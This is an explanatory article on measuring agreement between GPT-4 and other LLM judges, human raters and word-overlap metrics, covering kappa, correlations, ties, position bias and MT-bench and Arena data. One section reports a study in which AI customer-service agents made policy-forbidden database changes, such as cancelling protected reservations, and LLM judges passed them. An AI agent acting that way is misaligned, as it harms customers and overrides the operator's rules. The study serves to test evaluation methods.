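# Agreement between GPT-4 judges, human raters and automated metrics on chatbot responses

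## Human raters, LLM judges and automated metrics, and how their agreement is measured

Chatbot answers are hard to score because they are free text and most questions have many acceptable answers. Nobody can write an answer key that covers every good way to explain a mortgage, for example. Developers and researchers who compare chatbots therefore use three kinds of scorer. Human raters are experts, paid crowd workers or volunteers who score or compare answers. An automated metric is a fixed computation on the text, such as a count of the words it shares with a reference answer. An LLM judge is a large language model, the same kind of system that runs the chatbots. It receives the question, one or two answers and instructions, and returns a score or a choice.

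Human opinion is the usual standard because people use the answers, but it is slow and expensive to collect. LLM judges are much cheaper. Their use spread quickly after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute for human raters. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used an LLM judge. Whether the substitution is sound depends on how closely LLM judges and people agree, and agreement can be defined in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same data.

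### One question, scored three ways

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Chatbot A replies, "Yes. Leave the rice out overnight, freeze it in a sealed bag, and use it within a month." Chatbot B replies, "You can. Spread it on a tray so it cools fast, then freeze portions in airtight containers; they keep for several weeks."

A human rater who knows that rice left out overnight can cause food poisoning will prefer B. A rater who does not know this may well prefer A, which is shorter and tidier.

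A word-overlap metric compares an answer with a reference answer, such as "Yes. Cool the rice quickly, freeze it in a sealed bag, and use it within a month." Answer A contains 15 of the reference's 17 words (88%), and Answer B contains 5 (29%). The metric scores the dangerous answer, A, far higher because it gives the few words that make it dangerous no more weight than any others. BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used metrics, are more elaborate counts of this kind, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. Rule-based checks are also automated metrics. One example is "under 30 words", which both answers pass.

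An LLM judge reads the question and both answers and writes a verdict. A good judge will flag the rice left out overnight and choose B, but a weaker one may miss the problem, as the second human rater did.

### Judging formats

The rice example used pairwise comparison, in which the judge chooses between two answers. For this format, Zheng and colleagues instructed the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and end with A, B or a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. Grading against a reference adds a correct solution to the prompt and works with either format. It helps most on questions that have a correct solution, such as arithmetic. The judge model can also write the reference, as it did for mathematics problems, where Zheng's team had it solve each problem separately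 and then added its solution to the judging prompt. When the judge could see the candidate answers while solving the problem, it often copied their mistakes.

Single-answer grading takes fewer verdicts than pairwise comparison when there are many chatbots. It needs one verdict per chatbot on each question, while comparing every pair of n chatbots takes n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten chatbots and 1,225 for fifty. But single-answer grades are coarser, since two answers of different quality can both get an 8, and they can vary between judge models, so an 8 from one may be a 6 from another.

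Researchers often convert scores into pairwise verdicts by letting the higher score win. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn against relying on this conversion. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them together. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so no ranking fits all three.

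People also have trouble with absolute scales. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a voter with a private standard for what is acceptable, who rejects both answers if neither meets it and otherwise picks the better one. The standard can rise without changing how the voter ranks the answers. This apparently happened in votes on unchanged chatbots from 2023 and 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often, while in 2024 the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Pairwise choices don't require voters to remember a standard, which makes votes from different months easier to compare.

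### Order and ties

The order of the two answers in the prompt influences LLM judges' verdicts, which is called position bias. Judges from 2023 mostly favoured the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three newer judges favoured the second, and one of them did so in almost every case where the order affected its verdict. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

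The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and if the verdict flips, the researcher records a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore produces a tie instead of a false win. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, still followed this rule with current judges, and also recorded a tie if the judge declared one in either order. Researchers can instead ask once with the answers in random order, which takes half as many judgments. Over many pairs the bias then favours neither chatbot, though the order may still decide any single verdict.

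The swap rule has a side effect. An LLM judge's "tie" can mean that it found the answers equal or that it contradicted itself, whereas a person who looks at a pair once can only mean the former. Reported agreement therefore depends heavily on what the researcher does with ties:

- If ties stay in as a third outcome, two raters who choose at random, with equal odds, agree 33% of the time.
- If every item with a tie drops out, random raters agree 50% of the time. Real agreement usually rises too, because the close calls have left the sample.
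- For win rates, the share of comparisons a chatbot wins, a tie normally counts as half a win for each side.

Leaving out ties can greatly raise a judge's measured accuracy. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which concerns the relevance of search results, the judge model Gemma was right on 50% of pairs when ties counted as misses and on 89% when they were excluded. The higher figure covers only the 56% of pairs on which Gemma gave a consistent answer.

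Some researchers also count how often two raters do not choose opposite winners. This rate can be much higher than the rate of exact agreement, for human raters too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, human annotators gave identical verdicts on 44% of comparisons and opposite verdicts on 10%.

### How Arena collects votes

Many of the human judgments in this field come from Arena, a public website that began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Arena (2026) reports a total of more than 82 million votes.

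On the Chatbot Arena website, a visitor types any prompt. The site picks two chatbots and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting before voting. The classic interface has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparison over scoring because they could not expect a crowd of strangers to apply one grading scale consistently.

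Arena shows the chatbots' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway voters. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, nor do votes in the mode where users pick the two models themselves. A chatbot can still reveal its identity by naming itself or its maker, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations containing such names.

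The site draws some pairs more often than others. Its current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allow extra battles for new and leading models, and the rating calculation reweights the votes to compensate. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, which uses Bradley–Terry ratings to combine the pairwise results into one strength score per chatbot.

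These data are weak for measuring agreement because each battle has only one vote, from a user with no instructions about what to value. Han and Kim point out that when an LLM judge disagrees with that vote, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the judge was wrong or the voter had unusual taste. Distinguishing the two requires several people to vote on the same answers, which the 2023 MT-bench study arranged with expert raters and a fixed set of questions.

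### Agreement on labels: percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. For groups, Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two raters, one drawn at random from each group, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The measure doesn't correct for chance, so two people who flipped coins to choose between two verdicts would be expected to agree 50% of the time.

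Cohen's kappa takes luck out:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them without looking at the items. It is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two raters' shares for that label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

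Suppose a person and an LLM judge each judge the same 200 comparisons between chatbots X and Y, with no ties. In both columns below, the person and the LLM judge agree on 170 of them.

| | Both outcomes equally common | X wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 85 | 165 |
| Both choose Y | 85 | 5 |
| Person X, judge Y | 15 | 15 |
| Person Y, judge X | 15 | 15 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
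| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the even case Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. In the lopsided case Pe is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The lower kappa reflects the judge's poor agreement on Y, which it chose in only 5 of the 20 cases where the person did. A judge that always chose X without reading anything would reach 90% agreement, more than the judge in the table, and a kappa of exactly 0.

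Kappa can also be low when raters almost always agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of labels with a kappa of 0.067, because nearly every label was "correct". Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) attributes to it kappas slightly below zero on rule violations that hardly ever occurred. An adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at one half, which for two labels gives 2 × Po − 1. It would be 0.70 in both columns of the table, so it only puts percent agreement on a different scale. A low kappa on lopsided data is better read as a sign that the sample has too few of the rare cases to show whether the raters can recognise them. The solution is to collect more of those cases.

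Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the verdicts. The lopsided column records which chatbot won. If the answers had been randomly assigned to the left or right and the researcher had recorded "left" or "right" instead, both labels would be about equally common, Pe would fall to roughly 0.50, and the same verdicts would give a kappa near 0.70. Han and Kim record verdicts by position. Two published kappas are hard to compare without knowing what the labels were.

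Many papers describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, which labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. The bands are an arbitrary convention. Plain kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a ten-point scale it treats scores of 7 and 8 the same as scores of 1 and 10. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, as in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), where 0 and 0.5 count as closer than 0 and 1. Fleiss's kappa extends the chance correction to more than two raters.

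### Agreement on order: three correlations

For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Below, x is the human score for an item, y is the judge's score, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and n is the number of items.

- **Pearson's r** = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]. It measures how well a straight line links the two sets of scores. It ignores any constant difference in level or spread, so a judge that adds two points to everything loses nothing.
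- **Spearman's ρ** is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It ignores the size of the gaps, so a narrow lead counts the same as a huge one.
- **Kendall's τ** = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]. Take every pair of items; C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. It ignores how far apart in quality the reversed items are. A variant, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties.

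Kendall's τ is the easiest to picture. Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers τ by 2/36, or about 0.06.

High correlation does not imply agreement. If a person scores five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a judge scores them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, all three correlations are 1, yet the two never give the same score. This is harmless if the aim is to find the best answer, but if a company releases only answers that score 7 or more, the person passes two and the judge passes four. Correlation can also be low when agreement is high. If the lopsided verdicts in the table are coded as 1 for X and 0 for Y, Pearson's r is 0.17 despite 85% agreement.

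*Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore applies both kinds of test, and of the 36 judges that passed on correlation, only 27 also passed on kappa. Even without a pass mark, the choice of measure can change how strong the agreement looks. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two LLM judges' scores for the same 80 answers had a τ of 0.38 and a ρ of 0.42, but the two scores were within 0.1 of each other for 66% of the answers, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The 66% would probably give a reader a better impression of the agreement than the τ would.

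### Single verdicts and whole chatbots

Verdict-level agreement measures how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item. System-level correlation measures how similarly they rank the chatbots, once each rater's verdicts have been averaged over many items into one win rate or score per chatbot.

A judge can match people's overall win rates without agreeing with them on individual prompts, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose people and a judge each prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y on 600 of 1,000 prompts, so both give X a 60% win rate. If the judge's choices are unrelated to the people's, the two will match on about 52% of prompts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is the rate expected by chance and gives a kappa of 0.

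Suppose people compare chatbots X and Y on 1,000 prompts and prefer X on 520, and the judge agrees with them on 900. If people chose X and the judge chose Y in all 100 disagreements, the judge chose X on only 420 prompts. Agreement is 90%, yet the judge ranks Y above X, reversing the human result. Errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average, but adding more prompts doesn't remove the bias from errors that consistently favour one chatbot.

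Whether agreement on single verdicts or on the ranking of chatbots matters more depends on how the judge is used. A leaderboard only has to rank the chatbots correctly, so it can tolerate a good deal of noise in single verdicts, while a company that uses a judge to block bad answers one at a time needs the single verdicts to be reliable. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports both kinds of agreement for search systems, using Cohen's kappa for single relevance judgments and Kendall's τ for the ranking of the systems.

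System-level figures also rest on fewer data points than they seem to. Han and Kim's judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers, but the answers came from only nine chatbots, so the rank correlation is based on nine points and can change noticeably when two adjacent chatbots swap ranks.

### Why people's agreement with each other is the yardstick

An agreement rate of 80% means little by itself, because raters might reach it easily on questions with an obviously better answer and never on questions of taste. When there is no answer key, the natural comparison is how often two people agree on the same items. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) starts from the rule that models should not have to meet a higher standard than human annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports the two rates side by side, which is the usual layout. Its LLM judge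 agreed with people on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. More generally, if each person independently picks the majority answer A with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person with probability p. At p = 0.8, these figures are 68% and 80%. The judge only has to share the majority's preference to reach the higher figure. The true upper limit is the rate at which the majority verdict matches individual people, which Zheng's team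 also calculated.

Comparing LLM–human agreement with human–human agreement is fair only if both figures are calculated on the same items, with ties handled the same way. Vague instructions or careless raters lower human–human agreement, and an LLM judge can then match it even if its judgments are poor.

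## What automated metrics capture in a chatbot's answer and what they miss

Researchers built BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summarization, where a good output should resemble a text that a person has already written. A good chatbot answer can share few words with the reference answer, which is why scoring by word overlap gave the dangerous advice about rice the higher score.

### Three metrics on one example

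A customer asks a shop about returning a kettle, and two chatbots answer. The reference answer is "You can return it within 30 days for a refund." One chatbot replies, "Yes, we give full refunds for the first 30 days," which is correct but worded differently. The other replies, "You can return it within 90 days for a refund," which has one wrong number. All three texts are ten words long, so length doesn't affect the comparison.

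In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues start from n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, BLEU takes the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, so an answer can't score well by repeating "the". The four shares, p₁ to p₄, are then combined:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

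BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. If the answer is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

ROUGE measures how much of a reference text appears in the chatbot's answer. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) defines ROUGE-1 as the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and ROUGE-2 as the share of its pairs of adjacent words that do. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. In its simplest form, it divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference.

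| | Correct, reworded | Wrong, similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Matching word pairs | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Matching runs of three | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Matching runs of four | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The wrong answer scores far higher on every metric. The correct answer gets a BLEU of exactly 0 because BLEU multiplies the precisions for each n-gram length, and one length has no matches. Most software avoids this by adding a small constant, which produces a very low score instead of 0.

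A second reference helps because BLEU counts matches with any reference. If the shop adds "We give refunds for the first 30 days", the correct answer's BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.58, but this is still lower than the wrong answer's score, which stays at 0.66.

BERTScore was an attempt to credit rewording. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric replaces exact matching with three steps:

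1. A language model such as BERT turns every word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the words around it.
2. Each word in the reference is paired with the most similar word in the answer, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The average of these similarities is the recall, R. Pairing in the other direction gives the precision, P.
3. The score is F = 2PR / (P + R).

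The correct kettle answer now gets credit for "refunds" and probably some for "give". But the wrong answer repeats nine of the ten reference words in the same positions, with similarities close to 1. Even if "90" counted as completely unlike "30", the average would be about 0.9, and two numbers in the same position tend to have similar vectors. A reworded sentence is unlikely to score higher. BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight, which would make the number count for more than "a" or "for", but the metric still can't detect that the number determines whether the answer is true.

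Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to match human judgment on average over a test corpus, not on single sentences. On about 500 sentences, it ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as the human judges did. They argued that unlucky phrasing hurts all systems alike and so cancels out. That assumption is less safe for chatbots, because a chatbot whose usual style differs from the references loses points on every question.

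### How well the metrics matched people

By 2016, researchers were routinely scoring dialogue systems with BLEU. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) examined whether BLEU was suitable for this. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the ratings from 23 of them.

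On the Twitter conversations, the best metric was a version of BLEU that counts only matching words and word pairs, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. Standard BLEU reached 0.34 and ROUGE 0.12. On the Ubuntu conversations, no metric had a statistically significant correlation. Rater disagreement doesn't explain these results, because the ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at about 0.95. The replies also differed enough in quality to tell apart, ranging from random utterances to ones written by people.

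The 0.36 correlation with human ratings fell to 0.20 when Liu, Lowe and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the", so part of the agreement came from words that carry little meaning. The study is small, with 100 replies per dataset and one reference reply for each, and the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.52. One of their examples shows why the metric fails. Someone suggests seeing a movie, and the reference reply declines, while the system's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the system's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

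LLM judges don't need a reference. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a definition of one criterion, such as coherence, and had it write its own evaluation steps. GPT-4 then followed those steps to score each text, usually from 1 to 5. Judges tend to give the same whole number over and over, so G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

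score = Σ p(s) × s

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking it the same question 20 times. They compared the results with human ratings of news summaries from SummEval and conversational replies from Topical-Chat. The figures below are Spearman correlations averaged over four criteria for each dataset.

| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
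|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.165 | 0.244 |
| BLEU | not reported | 0.259 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 | 0.273 |
| UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation | 0.474 | 0.417 |
| GPT-3.5 with G-Eval | 0.401 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4 with G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.588 |

GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings more than twice as strongly as the word-based metrics did, on both summaries and dialogue. The self-written steps and the probability weighting contributed little, since the correlation on summaries was 0.500 without the steps and 0.502 without the weighting. The choice of model mattered more on summaries, where GPT-3.5 with the same method did worse than UniEval. On dialogue, the two GPT models were almost level.

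A correlation of 0.514 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and some of it was systematic. G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even when people preferred the writers' work. Liu, Iter and colleagues suspected that the judge and the summarizer used the same criteria for a good summary. They also noted that people hardly agreed with each other on these comparisons, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement).

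SummEval is still a standard test for newer judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) ran 17 open-weight models on it, and *SLMJury* (2026) used its 1,600 summaries to test small models.

### BLEU with better references

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reopened the question of how well BLEU can judge chatbot answers by testing it with references written by several strong language models. On 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five references agreed with the visitor's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with about 77% for two reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score answers.

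Always picking the longer answer agrees with human votes 65.1% of the time on the same data, so BLEU's gain over this baseline is about nine percentage points. BLEU's agreement with humans also depends heavily on which model writes the references. One reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72%, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, worse than picking by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

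These results contradict the 2016 ones less than they seem to. Much of the judging happens when a strong model writes a good reference answer to each prompt, and BLEU then measures how close the chatbot's answer is to it. In one example, the prompt asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, and both language headings got a higher BLEU score. The method takes little compute once the references exist. Chang and colleagues also trained chatbots to maximize BLEU, with results close to those from a reward model. The method is less promising for ranking today's best chatbots, because metrics correlate less with human judgments as the models get stronger, at least in question answering.

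### One chatbot, three kinds of evaluation

Abeysinghe and Circi (2024), in *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, used human raters, an LLM judge and an automated metric to score a chatbot that answers questions about education reports. They used 40 questions, ranging from simple recall to evaluation. An expert and a novice wrote reference answers, and another expert and another novice rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, informativeness, relevance, clarity and freedom from hallucination. The LLM judge was GPT-3.5, which also ran the chatbot. The automated metric was BLEURT, a trained model that compares an answer with a reference.

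The human raters, the GPT-4 judge and the automated metrics barely agreed. On recall questions, the median score for correctness was 2 from the expert, 5 from the novice and 4 from the judge. On questions that required applying facts, BLEURT averaged 0.44 against the expert's references and 0.24 against the novice's, so the score depended on who had written the reference. People never preferred the chatbot's answers on these questions, yet the judge gave those answers a median of 5 for correctness. For clarity, the judge's median was 5 on every type of question, while the expert's ranged from 2 to 4.

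Abeysinghe and Circi concluded that the three methods correlated very little and that people should evaluate critical applications. The evidence for low correlation is thin because they give no correlation coefficients, and their two human raters agreed so poorly (an alpha of 0.12 on correctness and 0.52 on clarity) that no scorer could have matched both. GPT-3.5 grading its own answers was also about the weakest judge available to a researcher in 2024. The study does show that a developer who uses one expert, one novice, one LLM judge and one metric can get four different assessments of the same chatbot.

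### A rule that caught what judges passed

When a chatbot can act as well as talk, a simple automated check may evaluate it better than an LLM judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied AI customer-service agents in tau2-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, a written company policy and a database that the agents can change. The study covers 2,160 conversations, each about an airline booking or a shop order. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database and the required actions with a correct solution. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript, including the agent's database commands.

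The judge agreed with the benchmark on 56.2% of episodes. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it passed almost every episode, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. A judge that passed every episode would have agreed on 53.4%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from Im's counts, is about 0.07.

The rule-based check compares whether the task should change the database with whether the agent changed it. Two people labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy prohibited it. The rule caught all 11, but the judge passed every one. The judge still passed 10 when given the full transcripts, and giving it the policy didn't help.

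A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. Adding the policy to its prompt made it stricter but not much better at telling good episodes from bad. It then passed none of the 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the human raters considered entirely correct.

The rule catches every forbidden change because someone has specified for each task whether a change is allowed, information the judges lacked. It detects almost nothing else. Human raters found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the rule missed 29 of them, mostly because a change was due and the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule matched the human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly in an estimated 77% of episodes, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, a difference well within the margin of error.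 Comparison with the full correct solution reached 82%, but someone has to write that solution for every task.

### What a fixed computation can check

An automated metric is reliable when someone can state the correct outcome before the chatbot answers. Such metrics can check length limits, required formats, exact numerical results, whether a program passes its tests, and whether a booking still exists. In the kettle example, BLEU and ROUGE rank the two answers in the wrong order, but a rule that requires "30 days" and rejects any other number of days tells them apart. However, that rule would also pass the incorrect answer "You cannot get a refund in the first 30 days."

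A person or a capable model has to read the answer to catch that sentence, and to judge whether an unfamiliar explanation is right, clear, and addresses what the user wanted to know. Overlap with a reference can approximate some of these judgments when the references are good and similar in length to the answers, but it is more reliable for averages over many prompts than for any single answer.

Automated metrics can capture part of a chatbot's compliance with a written policy, but no method in Im's study measured it well. The rule-based scorer, the benchmark's own scoring and the judges all did no better than always answering "compliant", which would have been right in an estimated 69% of episodes. The two human raters initially agreed on only 65% of the episodes. Im suggests splitting a policy into clauses, writing a check for each clause that can be tested against the record of the agent's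 actions, and separating out the clauses that need interpretation.

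## How often GPT-4 and people preferred the same answer in the first experiments

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other comes from the 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Its best-known result, an agreement rate above 80%, is accurate but covers only the comparisons in which neither GPT-4 nor the human rater declared a tie.

### The questions, the chatbots and the raters

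MT-bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng's team wrote, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. One question asks first for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

Six chatbots answered the questions. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 were commercial products. LLaMA-13B was a base model with no training as an assistant, and Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B were versions of LLaMA trained as assistants.

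The 58 human raters were mostly graduate students, and the team paid them $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. They worked from nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, saw two answers without the models' names, and voted on the first turn, then the second. They could skip up to five questions and, for some mathematics and reasoning questions, look at a reference solution. LMSYS, the research group behind the study, published the data in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), which reports 3,300 of these votes.

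The team also drew 3,000 votes at random from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena. The sampled votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered nine chatbots. GPT-4 judged both sets of answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

### Two counting rules

Zheng and colleagues reported every result under two rules. The first keeps ties, including flipped verdicts, as a third outcome. The second drops every comparison in which either judge's verdict counts as a tie.

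| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters choosing at random | 33% | 50% |
| **MT-bench, first turn** | | |
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 85% |
| Two human raters | 63% | 81% |
| **MT-bench, second turn** | | |
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 85% |
| Two human raters | 67% | 82% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | |
| GPT-4 and the voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and the voter | 54% | 83% |
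| Claude-v1 and the voter | 53% | 84% |

The published vote counts make it possible to work out roughly what happened in the first-turn comparisons:

| | GPT-4 and a human rater | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both declared a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One tie, one winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

The first rule counts the top two rows as agreement, which gives 66% for GPT-4 and 63% for people. The second rule keeps only the comparisons with the same winner or opposite winners, so GPT-4's agreement is 54 out of 64, or 85%. The 19-point difference comes entirely from how the rules treat ties, so "over 80%" and "two thirds" both fairly describe the same verdicts.

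Excluding ties also makes weak judges look better. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was ten points lower than GPT-4's with ties included, but only four points lower without them. GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent verdicts more often when the order of the answers changed, so more of its hard cases were counted as ties and excluded. Only about half of its comparisons remained, compared with 63% of GPT-4's.

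Whether or not ties were included, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. There is little evidence that it did better. Sampling error could produce a lead about as large as the one without ties (85% against 81%), and with ties included the lead disappears on the second turn. GPT-4 also fell well short of the upper limit, which is how often the majority verdict matches an individual rater (81% with ties and 90% without on the first turn). However, no judge could realistically reach that limit, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority and the average comparison had fewer than two votes.

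*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed the 761 comparisons that had at least two human votes, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. A win and a loss counted as a larger disagreement than a win and a tie. Alpha was 0.478 among human raters and 0.396 between GPT-4 and the human raters, so GPT-4 did somewhat worse than a person by this measure. Qwen 3, an open model from 2025, reached 0.426.

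Judges from 2026 do about as well as GPT-4 on these votes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found agreement between 79% and 85% when they left out human ties. Cohen's kappa was much lower, between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole difference, although they say it does, because 85% agreement on two equally common outcomes gives a kappa of 0.70. The kappa figures apparently include the ties that the percentages leave out. If the three outcomes were about equally common, a kappa of 0.51 would mean roughly 67% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

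### Showing raters GPT-4's reasons

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the MT-bench website showed GPT-4's explanation and offered three replies: the judgment was reasonable but the rater would keep their vote, it was reasonable and the rater wanted to change their vote, or it was wrong. Raters called the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote.

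Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, and they may be right. In one example, the task was to write headlines that addressed ethical dilemmas, and GPT-4 pointed out that one chatbot's headlines left them out, which a hurried rater could easily miss. But raters saw an explanation only when it contradicted them, and nobody tested how many would have accepted an equally fluent argument for the worse answer. The 34% therefore includes both corrected mistakes and cases where raters were merely persuaded. In the other 41%, raters found GPT-4's view reasonable and still disagreed, which suggests that many of these pairs had no single right verdict.

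Later work on a different task also suggests that people should vote before they see a judge's opinion. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), assessors decided whether a passage supported a sentence. Those who worked from scratch agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time, while those who edited GPT-4o's labels tended to accept them unless they were obviously wrong.

### Order

To measure position bias, Zheng's team had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of pairs and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was deliberately hard because two answers from the same chatbot are often about equally good. GPT-4's consistency varied by subject, from 36% in the humanities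 to 86% in mathematics and coding.

Besides swapping the answers, the team tried adding three sample judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. But the longer prompt cost four times as much, and GPT-4 agreed with people no more often than before, so the team left the samples out.

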